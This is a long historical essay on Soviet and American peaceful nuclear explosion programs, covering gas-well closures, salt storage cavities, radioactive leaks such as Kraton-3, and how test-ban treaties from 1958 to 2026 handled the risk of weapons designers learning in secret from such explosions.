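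The engineers decided to squeeze the well shut by setting off a nuclear explosion beside it. Such an explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward hard enough to close any hole within about 25 to 50 meters, depending on the yield. Getting that close was difficult because the target was almost a mile down and nobody had recorded its exact position. Drillers bored two slanting holes toward it, aiming for a thick layer of clay that would hold back the gas once the well had closed, and used acoustic and electromagnetic measurements to estimate the distance. The closer hole passed within about 35 meters, give or take 10. Crews cooled it so that the explosive would survive the heat, lowered a 30-kiloton device and sealed it in. They detonated the device on September 30, 1966, and the flame went out 23 seconds later.

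| Gas field | Explosion | Yield (kilotons) | Depth (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urtabulak, Uzbekistan | September 1966 | 30 | About 1,450 | Closed in 23 seconds |
| Pamuk, Uzbekistan | May 1968 | 47 | 2,440 | Closed after seven days |
| Mayskii, Turkmenistan | April 1972 | 14 | 1,720 | Closed |
| Krestishche, Ukraine | July 1972 | 3.8 | 2,483 | Closed |
| Kumzhinskiy, northern Russia | May 1981 | 37.6 | 1,511 | Failed |

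At Pamuk the gas had been spreading through the upper rock for months, so it kept flowing for a week until that supply ran out. The last attempt failed, perhaps because the engineers had poor information about where the well was. The ministry reported no radioactivity above normal levels at the surface after any of the five attempts.

This use avoided most of the problems of the others. Each emergency took one explosion, there was no radioactive product to sell, and the alternative was a fire that crews had failed to put out. Nordyke grants that engineers with American equipment might have closed the wells by ordinary means, but he thinks the method could still be useful in an emergency.

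### Sounding, storage, oil and waste

The Ministry of Geology used nuclear explosions to map rock layers deep underground. Shock waves change speed and direction where one kind of rock meets another, so geologists could infer the layers beneath a line of seismometers from the waves' arrival times. Chemical explosions had revealed the crust to a depth of 30 or 40 kilometers, and nuclear explosions, mostly of less than 10 kilotons, revealed the structure down to 200 or 300. Between 1971 and 1988 the ministry surveyed 15 lines, each 1,500 to 4,000 kilometers long, typically using three or four explosions and hundreds of portable seismometers per line. Helicopters placed many of the seismometers in areas without roads.

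The weapons ministry says these surveys confirmed about 20 gas and condensate deposits in Siberia. Nordyke expects their main value to be scientific, since they show rock far deeper than any oil or gas well. Even so, surveying had the best claim to success of all the program's uses, because each explosion produced its data in seconds and nothing had to be brought to the surface afterward.

The gas industry needed storage for gas condensate, which in several large fields contained so much hydrogen sulfide that storing it above ground would have required expensive corrosion-resistant pressure tanks. A cavity in salt does not corrode, and a nuclear explosion could make one quickly. The first storage cavity, made in 1970 with a 2.3-kiloton explosion, stayed in service for 18 years. Near Astrakhan, a city of more than half a million people, engineers limited the shaking by setting off small explosions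 a few minutes apart, as many as six in one day. The cavities let the new gas plant there start operating well before ordinary storage would have been ready.

Salt flows slowly under pressure, so an empty cavity gradually closes unless something inside pushes back. From 1987 the engineers noticed that the six Astrakhan cavities they were keeping empty as a reserve had lost up to 40 percent of their volume. The walls broke up, and water got into five of the cavities. Water is especially dangerous in a salt cavity because most of the radioactive material lies in the hardened salt at the bottom and dissolves along with it.

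| Site | Cavities | Lost to flooding, shrinkage or collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Azgir, Kazakhstan (mostly experimental) | 10 | 6 |
| Near Orenburg, Russia (two projects) | 3 | 0 |
| Astrakhan, Russia | 15 | 6 |
| Karachaganak, Kazakhstan | 6 | 1 |

Nordyke says that almost half the cavities at Azgir and Astrakhan failed, which comes to 12 out of 25. The ministry reported that no radioactive brine from Astrakhan had reached the surface, but Nordyke cites a published report of radioactive springs there. When he wrote, the ministry had not explained the purpose of seven explosions at Azgir. He lists them under heavy-element production and thinks the engineers may have wanted a stock of cavities for making fissile material. But in four of the seven they fired two or three devices at once, which suggests to him that these were weapons tests moved from Semipalatinsk.

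Using nuclear explosions to increase oil and gas output worked better in the Soviet Union than in the United States. At the first oil field, in 1965, three small explosions raised output about 40 percent above the forecast. At a gas field in Yakutia, in eastern Siberia, one well's output rose from at most 5,000 cubic meters a day to more than 100,000. Nordyke estimates that the Yakutian increase was two to three times that in the American tests, perhaps because the Yakutian gas was in limestone and dolomite, while the American gas was mostly in shale.

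But two explosions in 1969 under the Osinskii oil field, near the city of Perm, caused serious contamination. Operators there pumped water into the ground to push out the oil. By 1978 cesium-137 and strontium-90 were turning up in nearby wells, and over the next ten years the contamination spread to about 65 wells. Refineries in Perm refused the oil, and the ministry confirmed the refusal. Unlike Soviet consumers, industrial customers could refuse a radioactive product if they knew what was in it.

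Nordyke writes that, despite the higher output, Soviet industry never used explosions in oil and gas fields on an industrial scale. He attributes this to the very large number of wells needed and to public resistance to radioactive products, as in the United States. The second reason is doubtful because the Soviet public had not been told about the explosions, and the refineries' refusal is better evidence of resistance to radioactive products.

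Two explosions in 1973 and 1974 opened up deep, cracked rock to take waste from a soda factory and an oil refinery. By 1993 the soda factory alone had pumped 23 million cubic meters of waste into the rock, and monitoring wells had found none in the layers above. Nordyke finds it "curious" that nobody repeated this, and no Russian source explains why either.

### The leaks

The worst accident happened on August 24, 1978, at Kraton-3, a seismic shot in Yakutia. The crew had melted some of the permafrost around the hole while drilling or plugging it. When the device exploded, the plug failed and radioactive steam and gas burst out. The cloud covered 80 workers, according to Koralova's *The Soviets Conducted Dozens of 'Peaceful' Nuclear Explosions* (The Moscow Times, 2023). The wind carried measurable radioactivity 150 kilometers over forest and tundra.

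Andrei Ozharovsky, a physicist and antinuclear campaigner, visited the site in 2023. He found cesium-137, dead trees still standing for two or three kilometers in one direction, and dose rates of 0.5 to 1.4 microsieverts an hour, against about 0.08 in normal forest. A person who stayed on the worst spot for a year would receive about 12 millisieverts, about 17 times the normal dose there. The accident probably had little effect on health beyond the crew, because nobody lives on the site. No one has published the workers' doses.

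Accounts differ on what the Kristall explosion, also in Yakutia, released. In October 1974 engineers fired a 1.7-kiloton device at a depth of 98 meters to raise a small dam for a diamond mine, two or three kilometers from the settlement of Udachny. According to Nordyke, the ground rose in a dome without breaking open, and only gases escaped through the cracks, as the designers had expected. Koralova describes a radioactive cloud that spread over several kilometers. Both could be true, since gas that seeps through cracks still forms a cloud. Ozharovsky found no raised radiation there, probably because the mining company Alrosa had covered the site in 2006. Sargylana Kondakova, a co-founder of the activist group Free Yakutia Foundation, told Koralova that residents learned of the accidents only about 15 years later. Some blame the explosions for cancers, though no study has established a link.

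Early accounts of Globus-1, a 1971 seismic shot in the Ivanovo region northeast of Moscow, were too reassuring. Nordyke calls the leak minor and says crews cleaned the area, but Bellona, an environmental organization, reports that the site became a radioactive hot spot that threatened the Volga, and that the state waste company RosRAO later had to remove the remains.

Of the 112 contained explosions, 5 leaked promptly. Radioactive gas escaped at 26 sites, mostly when crews drilled back into a cavity or put it to use. That is a little more than one site in five, about the same share as among American weapons tests in Nevada. Secrecy made little difference to how often the engineers failed to contain an explosion, but it did affect what happened afterward. After Gnome leaked in front of 400 guests, the AEC had to account for it the same day, whereas the Soviet program could continue for another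 ten years after Kraton-3 without the people of Yakutia asking about it.

### Whether it paid

Nordyke concludes that some uses, including seismic sounding and oil stimulation, seem to have been worth their cost at little risk to the public. He thinks less of the salt storage cavities. In *СССР*, a conference abstract, Yuri Smirnov (Смирнов, 2002), one of the designers of the Soviet 50-megaton bomb, calls seismic sounding and the salt cavities the most successful uses and says they had a significant economic effect. He does not mention that many of the cavities had failed.

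The data behind such judgments are limited. The Yakutian gas field gained 100 million rubles in value, by one Soviet calculation, and the two waste sites saved between 170 and 270 million. Nordyke gives no matching figures for the cost of making the explosives or cleaning up the sites, and he writes that the ministry has released only a small fraction of its data. Russian advocates have since said the program saved billions of rubles. Alexei Yablokov, an ecologist who campaigned against nuclear power, replied that every use had a non-nuclear alternative.

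A full account would include the cost of guarding the sites. Васильев and colleagues, who do not oppose the program, argue that the main long-term danger is the radioactive material left at depth, which stays hazardous for hundreds of years, rather than the leaks that residents fear. Each kiloton melted 500 to 800 tons of rock, which hardened around most of that material and still holds it in. The specialists built their database so that later generations would know where it is. According to Koralova, most of the potentially dangerous sites now have no owner. The Soviet Union accepted more than 100 such sites in return for benefits that were real but fairly small for the national economy. James Schlesinger of the AEC had pointed out this drawback of large-scale use in the early 1970s.

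### How it ended

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985 and that August stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, hoping that the United States would follow. In a television address a year later, he called the decision difficult and said that the country had strictly kept to it (Горбачев, 1986, *Заявление Генерального секретаря ЦК КПСС М.С. Горбачева по советскому телевидению*). The pause lasted 18 months and covered peaceful explosions too. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's yearly totals, which combine weapons tests and peaceful explosions, fall from 27 in 1984 to 10 in 1985 and none in 1986, then rise to 23 in 1987.

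Program No. 7 resumed after its first moratorium. In 1987 engineers went back to the oil field in the Urals and the gas field in Yakutia. The last peaceful explosion, a seismic shot in the Arkhangelsk region of northern Russia, took place on September 6, 1988.

Nordyke attributes the end of the program to the next moratorium, which began in October 1989 and also covered peaceful explosions. But by then the Soviet Union had gone more than a year without a peaceful explosion, although it had continued testing weapons and had carried out at least one peaceful explosion every year from 1968 to 1985. Some accounts say the government had already agreed at the end of 1988 to stop them as part of Gorbachev's disarmament policy. That would explain the gap, but so would a lack of orders.

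Russian sources give some support to the idea that customers were losing interest. The use of explosions for digging had ended in 1974. The coal industry never asked for a second explosion, and the fertilizer ministry waited twelve years between its first and second. The gas industry fired its last shots at the big storage fields in 1984 and then kept seven of the cavities empty in reserve, which suggests that it had more than it needed. The geologists had surveyed a new line almost every year until 1984 and only occasionally after that. The program was probably shrinking before 1989, but the ministries of geology, oil and gas were still using explosions in 1987 and 1988. *Space protection of the earth*, from VNIITF, the laboratory once called Chelyabinsk-70, says that peaceful explosions were in greater demand in the Soviet Union than in the United States. The laboratory had an interest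 in saying so, but the explosions of 1987 and 1988 support the claim.

There is less evidence that cost ended the program. No Russian account describes a ministry dropping a use of nuclear explosions because it was too expensive, but so few figures are public that a ministry could have done so without leaving a record.

Soviet people began to campaign openly against nuclear projects only after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. In PIR Center's *Интервью с Александром Константиновичем Чернышевым* (2023), Alexander Chernyshev, a senior scientist at the former Arzamas-16, recalls an antinuclear "attack" without precedent for his generation, with demands to ban tests and close the test sites. The government stopped building several reactors. Under glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of greater openness, newspapers began to list the peaceful explosions and describe their consequences. On the Kola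 Peninsula in the Arctic, where two explosions had broken up phosphate ore, environmental groups demanded that there be no more. But many people did not hear about particular explosions until after 1988, so regional protest cannot have done much to stop the program, though it made a revival much harder.

The Soviet program ended mainly because Gorbachev wanted a ban on weapons tests, which far outweighed demand from the few remaining customers for peaceful explosions. According to VNIITF, when discussion of a complete ban began in the late 1980s, supporters of the ban wanted it to cover peaceful explosions so that nobody could use them as a pretext for improving warheads. Leonid Brezhnev had already offered to suspend peaceful explosions in 1977, during earlier talks on a test ban.

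Some of the scientists kept looking for customers. In 1991 people from Arzamas-16 set up a company called Chetek. It offered to destroy Russia's roughly 50,000 tons of chemical weapons by packing them into tunnels on Novaya Zemlya around a nuclear explosive. One or two rounds of blasting, each with a combined yield of 150 kilotons, might have been enough. The plan would have been quick and cheap, but it meant collecting thousands of tons of poison gas and its detonators in one place, and a device that exploded too weakly could have scattered the gas. Chetek asked to demonstrate the method on 20 tons in the spring of 1992, but Boris Yeltsin's government would not suspend the moratorium for the demonstration. The company seems to have disappeared by the end of 1993.

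## Peaceful explosions in the nuclear treaties, 1958 to today

The campaigners who insisted in the late 1980s that a test ban must cover peaceful explosions were repeating an argument from about thirty years earlier, that anyone who sets off a nuclear device learns whether its design works. A nuclear explosive made for digging may be heavier than a warhead and leave less fission debris, but the physics is much the same, and research on one helps with the other.

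Outside observers cannot see what the designers learned from an explosion. Suppose the designers have changed one part of a device and expect 40 kilotons if the change works and 5 if it fails. If the yield is 40 kilotons, they learn that the new part works, but foreign visitors who measure it learn only the size of the explosion. Banning elaborate instruments would not solve this because, as Nordyke points out, the final yield or an analysis of microscopic grains of debris could be enough proof, but only for the people who designed the device.

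This is a problem of distinguishability, meaning how well an outside observer can tell a technology's permitted use from its forbidden use. An observer can easily recognize a canal, but the explosions that dug it could also have tested a new weapon design.

The importance of this depends on what other nuclear tests governments allow. While the United States and the Soviet Union were testing weapons freely, neither could learn much from an explosion in a gas well that it couldn't learn at its own test site. Under a complete ban on weapons tests, a country that continued peaceful explosions would be the only one still learning from nuclear explosions. The exception therefore became harder to defend as governments came closer to a ban.

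### Controlling the devices, 1958 to 1961

American, British and Soviet diplomats began negotiating a test ban in Geneva in the fall of 1958. James Wadsworth, the American ambassador, wanted to keep the right to carry out peaceful explosions. That September Harold Brown, the Livermore physicist who had suggested a nuclear-dug canal through Israel, sent the AEC some ideas about which devices Plowshare could use, and the weapons laboratories were considering four.

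| Proposal | How it would limit secret learning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Use any device, with foreign observers but no instruments to measure its performance | The designers would collect less data | Nobody could prove that they had learned nothing |
| Put existing devices into an international stockpile on the day the ban began | No device could contain a new idea | The devices would soon be obsolete |
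| Use only devices supplied by the other side | The designers would not be testing their own work | Each side would probably supply only old designs |
| Let all the nuclear powers in the ban inspect each device | Everyone would learn about the same things | Each side would have to reveal secrets or use old designs |

The AEC preferred the stockpile, which dealt with secret learning better than the other proposals. But the stockpile would have crippled Plowshare, because Livermore had not yet developed its cleaner explosive for digging. Planners would probably have had to use something like the Sedan device, which produced heavy fallout.

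When Wadsworth raised the subject in December 1958, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, replied that there should be no nuclear detonations "for any purpose whatsoever". Ten days later his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said peaceful explosions might be possible if East and West carried out equal numbers and each side could examine the other's devices inside and out. Edward Teller had told Congress in March that only such an inspection would be effective, and that it "would give away a lot of information". He meant this as an argument against a test ban. Nordyke suspects that the Soviet government took up the idea for the same reason.

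In January 1959 Wadsworth proposed that a country could either draw a device from a guarded stockpile of old ones or use a new device if it let the other parties inspect it and see detailed drawings. Either way, the country would have to describe the project four months ahead, including the expected yield and the planned measurements. Wadsworth expected countries to reveal only obsolete designs, or special ones too heavy or bulky for military use.

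Tsarapkin dropped the stockpile from his reply but kept inspection and the rule of equal numbers. The Soviet Union had no program yet, so that rule would have let it veto every Western project by carrying out none of its own. The United States nevertheless accepted the Soviet conditions for the time being, and in March 1961 it agreed to full disclosure and inspection of the devices.

Inspection therefore failed because the wider talks failed. In August 1961 the Soviet Union decided to resume weapons tests, and the conference ended the following January, so nobody found out whether weapons designers would have handed over their drawings. During the 1963 negotiations on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the United States proposed allowing peaceful explosions by unanimous consent, but the Soviet negotiators declined.

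Even a working inspection system would have suited only countries that already had nuclear weapons. Countries would still have learned from the explosions, and inspection would have shared that knowledge. Sharing drawings of the devices with a country that had no nuclear weapons would have helped it build them.

### Article V

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids all its other members from acquiring them "or other nuclear explosive devices". The drafters included peaceful devices in the ban because a country able to make one could also make a bomb.

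India, Brazil and Argentina objected to giving up a technology that Americans and Russians were praising. To win them over, the United States suggested Article V, and the Soviet Union readily agreed. The article committed the nuclear powers to making any benefits of peaceful explosions available to members without nuclear weapons "on a non-discriminatory basis". They would charge as little as possible for the explosives and exclude research and development costs. Countries could obtain these benefits through an international body or directly from a nuclear power.

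This was the most practical answer yet to the problem of secret learning by customers. A nuclear power could bring its own device, set it off and leave behind a harbor or a gas well without teaching the customer how to build a bomb. It did not limit what the supplier might learn from the explosion.

No country ever received an explosion under Article V. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear work, opened an office for peaceful nuclear explosions and held five technical meetings on them between 1970 and 1976. The United States studied a canal across southern Thailand with the Thai government. It also studied a channel from the Mediterranean to the Qattara Depression, a desert basin below sea level, with Egypt and West Germany. Both projects would have used explosions for digging, so they faced the Limited Test Ban Treaty's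 rule against debris crossing a border, which had already held up the canal in Panama.

The larger difficulty was that the nuclear powers had little to offer under Article V. By the mid-1970s the United States had not dug a harbor or sold any gas from a nuclear well, and Soviet engineers had given up using nuclear explosions for excavation. Article V also failed to win over the countries it was meant for. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Argentina and Brazil stayed out until the 1990s. In 2000 the treaty's members agreed to interpret Article V in light of the newer ban on all nuclear explosions, which left the article with almost no effect.

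### India

India had not joined the treaty but took part in the IAEA's meetings, where it said it was interested in using nuclear explosions to mine copper. On May 18, 1974, it set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. It called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion experiment", intended to study how rock breaks, how the ground moves and how well radioactivity stays underground.

Plowshare's scientists had studied those things, so the description was not absurd. But the World Nuclear Association notes that the test was not part of any civil program, and India never used an explosion to mine copper. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientists, said publicly that the device had been a bomb.

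India had probably broken no treaty on nuclear explosions. It had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty allowed underground explosions if the debris stayed within the country's borders. Governments around the world still protested and rejected India's claim that the explosion was peaceful.

After India's test, exporting countries also changed the rules on nuclear trade, as Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, describes in the magazine Asterisk. They drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear items that they would sell only under IAEA inspection, then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set guidelines for sensitive exports. American intelligence analysts soon listed ten more countries that might build bombs. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and South Africa later gave up its weapons. Robichaud calls India's test a pivotal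 moment, but he credits security guarantees, sanctions and a growing norm as well as the export rules, so the test explains only part of this outcome.

These measures restricted materials and equipment rather than stated purposes. Inspectors could count plutonium, but they could not check what Indian scientists intended to do with the results of an explosion.

On May 11 and 13, 1998, India set off five more devices in the same desert and called them weapons tests. Pakistan tested its own weapons later that month. For the previous 24 years, describing its first explosion as "peaceful" had let India show that it could make a bomb without admitting that it had one.

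### One limit for weapons and peaceful explosions

By 1974 the two superpowers had largely swapped positions. Plowshare was nearly over, so American negotiators had little to lose by restricting peaceful explosions. The Soviet program was growing, and its engineers still hoped to dig the Kama-Pechora canal.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed that July, limited weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The Americans wanted the same limit for peaceful explosions wherever they took place. Igor Morokhov, a senior official of the Soviet atomic energy committee and a leading advocate of the program, wanted either no limit away from the test sites or one of 400 to 600 kilotons. The negotiators left the question to a separate agreement, which took another 18 months.

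The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of May 1976 gave each side part of what it wanted. No single explosion could exceed 150 kilotons, as the Americans had insisted, but a group fired together could total 1,500, apparently enough for the Soviet canal. If a group's total exceeded 150 kilotons, the other country could send observers and put sensors in holes nearby. Without these checks, a country might report ten explosions of 100 kilotons when one was really 500. No earlier American arms control agreement had provided for observers on site.

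Unlike the earlier proposals, the shared limit removed the need to hide weapons research in peaceful explosions. A country could still test a new weapon design under cover of a gas project, but it could also legally test the same design at its own test site. This worked only as long as weapons tests remained legal.

The observers were never sent, because neither country fired a peaceful explosion large enough to require them. Plowshare had ended by 1976, and the Soviet canal was losing support. By Nordyke's count, only 8 of the 128 Soviet devices exceeded 50 kilotons, and most were between 2 and 20. The elaborate rules therefore suited a canal that was not going to be built and hardly affected the explosions Soviet industry was using.

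Both governments kept to the limits for years without ratifying either treaty. The Arms Control Wonk collection *The return of nuclear testing?* describes how the 1974 treaty stalled in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. In the late 1980s, negotiators rewrote the verification rules to require on-site inspection of peaceful explosions above 35 kilotons and direct measurement of the yield above 50. Both treaties entered into force in December 1990, more than two years after the last peaceful explosion.

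### Brezhnev's concession

In 1977 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a complete test ban, for which the shared limit was no longer enough. The Soviet delegation, again led by Morokhov, wanted a separate agreement permitting peaceful explosions. The Americans and the British refused to consider it, and the issue became one of the main obstacles to a treaty.

One night, outside the formal sessions, Morokhov and his deputy Roland Timerbaev suggested three ideas to some of the American delegates. Each country could use the other's devices, each could have complete access to the other's designs, or the two could develop and build the devices together. The first two ideas dated from 1958. The third would have made it nearly impossible for either country to learn anything in secret, since the same team would have designed every device. But it would also have required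 weapons designers from hostile countries to work together, and the Americans paid it little attention.

Within two weeks, on November 2, 1977, Leonid Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would accept a moratorium on peaceful explosions for as long as the test ban lasted. Morokhov's superior soon replaced him as head of the delegation. Nordyke does not say what persuaded Brezhnev, but the American refusal must have helped, and the canal that needed the largest explosions was already in doubt.

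Brezhnev's concession depended on a treaty that was never concluded, so it did not limit the Soviet program at the time. Engineers kept setting off peaceful explosions during the negotiations, and Kraton-3, the worst accident, happened less than ten months after his speech. The talks stalled over other issues, and the Reagan administration later abandoned them. Still, Brezhnev had shown that the Soviet government valued a test ban more than the program, and Gorbachev made the same choice in the 1980s.

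### China's exception

When negotiations on a test ban resumed in 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the United States and Britain wanted to prohibit every nuclear explosion, and France supported a ban on peaceful ones. Russia went along without enthusiasm, and the Acronym Institute, a British group that followed the talks, reported that Russia had early reservations. China demanded an exception for peaceful explosions, though it had never shown any interest in them.

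*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the negotiations by a campaigner who reported on them from Geneva, describes China's argument for allowing peaceful nuclear explosions. Ambassador Sha Zukang said that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not "abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". A Chinese general conceded that the Americans and Russians had given up on such explosions, but did not think this was reason enough for a ban. China proposed allowing only the recognized nuclear powers to carry them out, under strict international control.

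Most delegates assumed that China would eventually give up the demand in exchange for something it wanted more. India then complicated the negotiations by proposing to extend the right to any member that had already conducted a peaceful nuclear explosion, a description that only India fitted. Pakistan, normally close to China, opposed any exception.

In February 1996 Iran proposed a compromise that many delegates liked, under which the treaty's members could permit a peaceful explosion in exceptional circumstances if four-fifths of them agreed. Russia suggested a moratorium that would last until somebody could show how to prevent such explosions from having any military benefit. Supporters of these proposals thought neither condition would ever be met, so the concession to China would have no practical effect.

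Campaigners and a few governments saw a danger in those conditions. If a country could carry out an explosion once it proved that the device had no military value, weapons laboratories would have a reason to hire teams and spend decades trying to prove it. One briefing warned that the compromise might become "a life-saver for the nuclear weapon laboratories". Under Iran's wording, countries without nuclear weapons might also have claimed a right to do the research. Mexico, which had been interested, changed its mind, and Australia, Canada, Germany and Japan also opposed the plans.

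This objection shows that secret learning can begin before any explosion. Even an unused exception can justify the research and keep the designers employed.

China gave way in stages. On June 6, 1996, Sha said that his government could accept "a temporary ban", and twelve days later China proposed reconsidering the ban at every conference reviewing the treaty. Canada told the Conference on Disarmament that it did not accept the concept of peaceful nuclear explosions, but it then helped China write a clause that opponents of such explosions could agree to.

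That clause, in Article VIII, requires a review conference to consider permitting "underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes" if any member asks. The conference can agree only by consensus, and must then recommend an amendment that rules out any military benefit. An amendment conference must also approve it by consensus, so a single country could block it at either stage. Regular reviews begin ten years after the treaty enters into force, so even if it entered into force now, China could not expect one before the end of 2036. The word "underground" excludes nuclear explosions to deflect an asteroid, one of the uses on the World Nuclear Association's list that still has supporters.

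The basic ban is in Article I, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). It forbids members to conduct "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The last four words cover peaceful explosions. Australia proposed this wording in March 1995. Under it, inspectors need only establish that a nuclear explosion took place, without having to judge the country's intentions.

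India refused to accept the treaty without a timetable for nuclear disarmament. The conference works by consensus, so it could not adopt the text. Supporters took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which approved it on September 10, 1996. According to Arnett, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, only India had declared unconditionally by the end of that year that it would not sign.

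### The ban in December 2026

The treaty has 188 signatures but is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, chosen because they had nuclear reactors when the treaty was being drafted, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but have not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and remains a signatory, but it withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

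Russia's withdrawal affected confidence more than the law, since the 1996 treaty was not in force anyway. The 1976 treaty is in force, and the World Nuclear Association describes it as governing peaceful explosions until the complete ban takes effect. On paper, the United States and Russia still have an agreement that permits contained peaceful explosions of up to 150 kilotons. They hold back because they have signed the 1996 treaty and have moratoriums on testing, and because nobody wants such an explosion.

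No country has openly set off a nuclear device since North Korea in September 2017. But in October 2025 President Trump ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, were unsure what he meant, because the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads and some people thought he meant missile tests. Russia also threatened to resume nuclear testing. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that Russia and China deny Trump's accusation that they have been testing.

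The most specific American allegation is that China carried out a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur, its old test site, in June 2020. According to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), remarks by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, the seismic data are inconclusive. The treaty's monitoring stations work, but inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site at short notice until the treaty enters into force.

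A country could muffle a small test by firing it in a large cavity, as Soviet engineers tried in 1976 in a salt cavity left by an earlier peaceful explosion. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives, meant to help detect such tests. The Trump administration is pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). As in 1959, nuclear rivals are discussing how much to show each other, though now they would open sites rather than devices.

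What a country can secretly learn from a test also explains why many American specialists oppose new tests. The United States has carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions and has the most data. The experts quoted in *Experts*, a news report (Losey, 2025), thought that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

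### Proposals to bring peaceful explosions back

A few people still propose new uses. In the 1990s, Russian weapons scientists suggested melting radioactive waste into rock with an underground explosion. They estimated that 100 kilotons could dispose of up to 200 tons for about $20 million. Nobody has taken this up, and the World Nuclear Association sees no moves to resume peaceful explosions anywhere.

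The most ambitious recent proposal is *Nuclear Explosions for Large Scale Carbon Sequestration* (2025), by Andy Haverly, then at the Rochester Institute of Technology. Basalt slowly absorbs carbon dioxide as it weathers, and does so faster as a fine powder, but crushing enough of it would take an enormous amount of energy. Haverly proposed crushing it with one nuclear explosion several kilometers beneath the seabed of the Southern Ocean. He calculated that absorbing 30 years of the world's emissions would take 3.86 trillion tons of basalt and a yield of 81 gigatons, more than 1,600 times that of the largest bomb ever tested.

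Haverly admits that his plan would violate the treaties, but thinks governments could make "special exceptions" because everyone would see that the purpose was to store carbon. Observers in 1958 could have seen the purpose of a canal too, but they worried about what the designers would learn, and Haverly writes that a device of this size would need much testing first. He argues that it would be too big to use as a weapon, but the smaller devices tested during development might not be. The plan also relies on ocean currents to spread the powdered rock, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the site would trap most of the radioactivity.

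By November he had moved to MIT and revised the plan with two colleagues. *Thermonuclear Explosions for Large-Scale Carbon Sequestration* (Haverly, Kim and Li, 2025) proposes removing 9 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year with 369 megatons of explosions, divided among many devices buried about 1.3 kilometers down. This plan is much closer to what Plowshare's engineers knew how to do. Crews would bring up the powdered rock and spread it on fields, along coasts or in rivers. The estimated cost is $0.68 per ton of carbon dioxide, but the estimate's $1.62 million a year for explosives appears to cover the fusion fuel and not the rest of each device.

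Even this version is far beyond anything the treaties ever allowed. At the 1976 limit of 150 kilotons per device, it would take 2,460 explosions a year, more than all countries combined have carried out since 1945. Fewer, larger devices would break the limit.

The rock would also raise the same problem as the gas from Rulison, because the explosions would make some of it radioactive and people would spread it on farmland. Haverly and colleagues propose shielding and explosives that use fusion alone, which nobody has built. Such an explosive would need no plutonium or enriched uranium, the materials that inspectors rely on to detect a weapons program. Developing one to store carbon would teach its designers how to build a bomb that inspectors could not easily find.

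## Which causes ended the two programs

Radiation, public opposition, economics and treaty politics all worked against peaceful nuclear explosions, but their importance varied by project. The ratings below are judgments of how much each cause helped to stop a project or keep a successful one from spreading.

| Project | Radiation | Public opposition | Economics | Treaty politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
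| Alaskan harbor (Chariot) | Strong, through the caribou | Strong | Some: no customer, so quitting was cheap | Some: the testing pause gave opponents time |
| Central American canal | Some, mostly through the treaty | Some: Panama's government objected | Strong in Panama, weak in Colombia | Strong |
| Pennsylvania gas storage (Ketch) | Some: people feared it | Strong | Weak | None |
| American gas wells | Strong, through licenses and customers | Strong, but mostly after the tests | Strong | None |
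| Soviet reservoirs | Some | None | Unclear | Some |
| Soviet canal (Kama-Pechora) | Weak by itself | Some, late, and about moving rivers | Some: wet ground reduced the saving | Strong |
| Soviet oil and gas wells | Some: refineries refused the oil | Weak | Unclear | Strong: the moratorium |
| Soviet salt cavities | Some: cavities flooded | None | Some: the industry had enough of them | Some: orders had already dried up |
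| Soviet surveys of the crust | Weak | Weak | Some: fewer orders | Strong: the moratorium |

Radiation appears in almost every row, but it stopped a project only when someone was in a position to act on it. In Alaska those people were the villagers and biologists, in Panama they were other governments that could cite a treaty, and in Perm it was a refinery that could refuse the oil. After the Kraton-3 accident in Yakutia, nobody outside the program was in that position, and it continued for ten more years.

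Radiation also had little to do with the final ban. Diplomats worried about what designers could learn from peaceful explosions, so the ban would have covered even a perfectly clean explosive. *Nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes*, a Livermore report, gives the same reason for the American position.

### Comparing the two countries

Nuclear digging failed in both countries, though "by the early 1970s" is slightly too early for the Soviet program. The American effort was over by 1970, but Soviet engineers kept digging until December 1974 and kept their canal in the plans for years after that. Both countries were bound by the same treaty and had the same trouble with wet ground, but only the American public could object. Public opposition therefore can't have been necessary to stop nuclear digging, however much it contributed in Alaska. This comparison is weaker evidence than two independent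 cases would be, because the programs shared a treaty and their engineers had been exchanging results since 1969.

Public opposition may explain why contained explosions became routine in the Soviet Union, where people could not refuse them, but not in the United States. Gas storage is the closest comparison. Columbia Gas wanted to use a nuclear explosion to create storage for about 13 million cubic meters of gas under a Pennsylvania forest, but dropped the plan in 1968 after a petition and a hostile public meeting. Two years later, the Soviet gas industry got the first of its 25 storage cavities.

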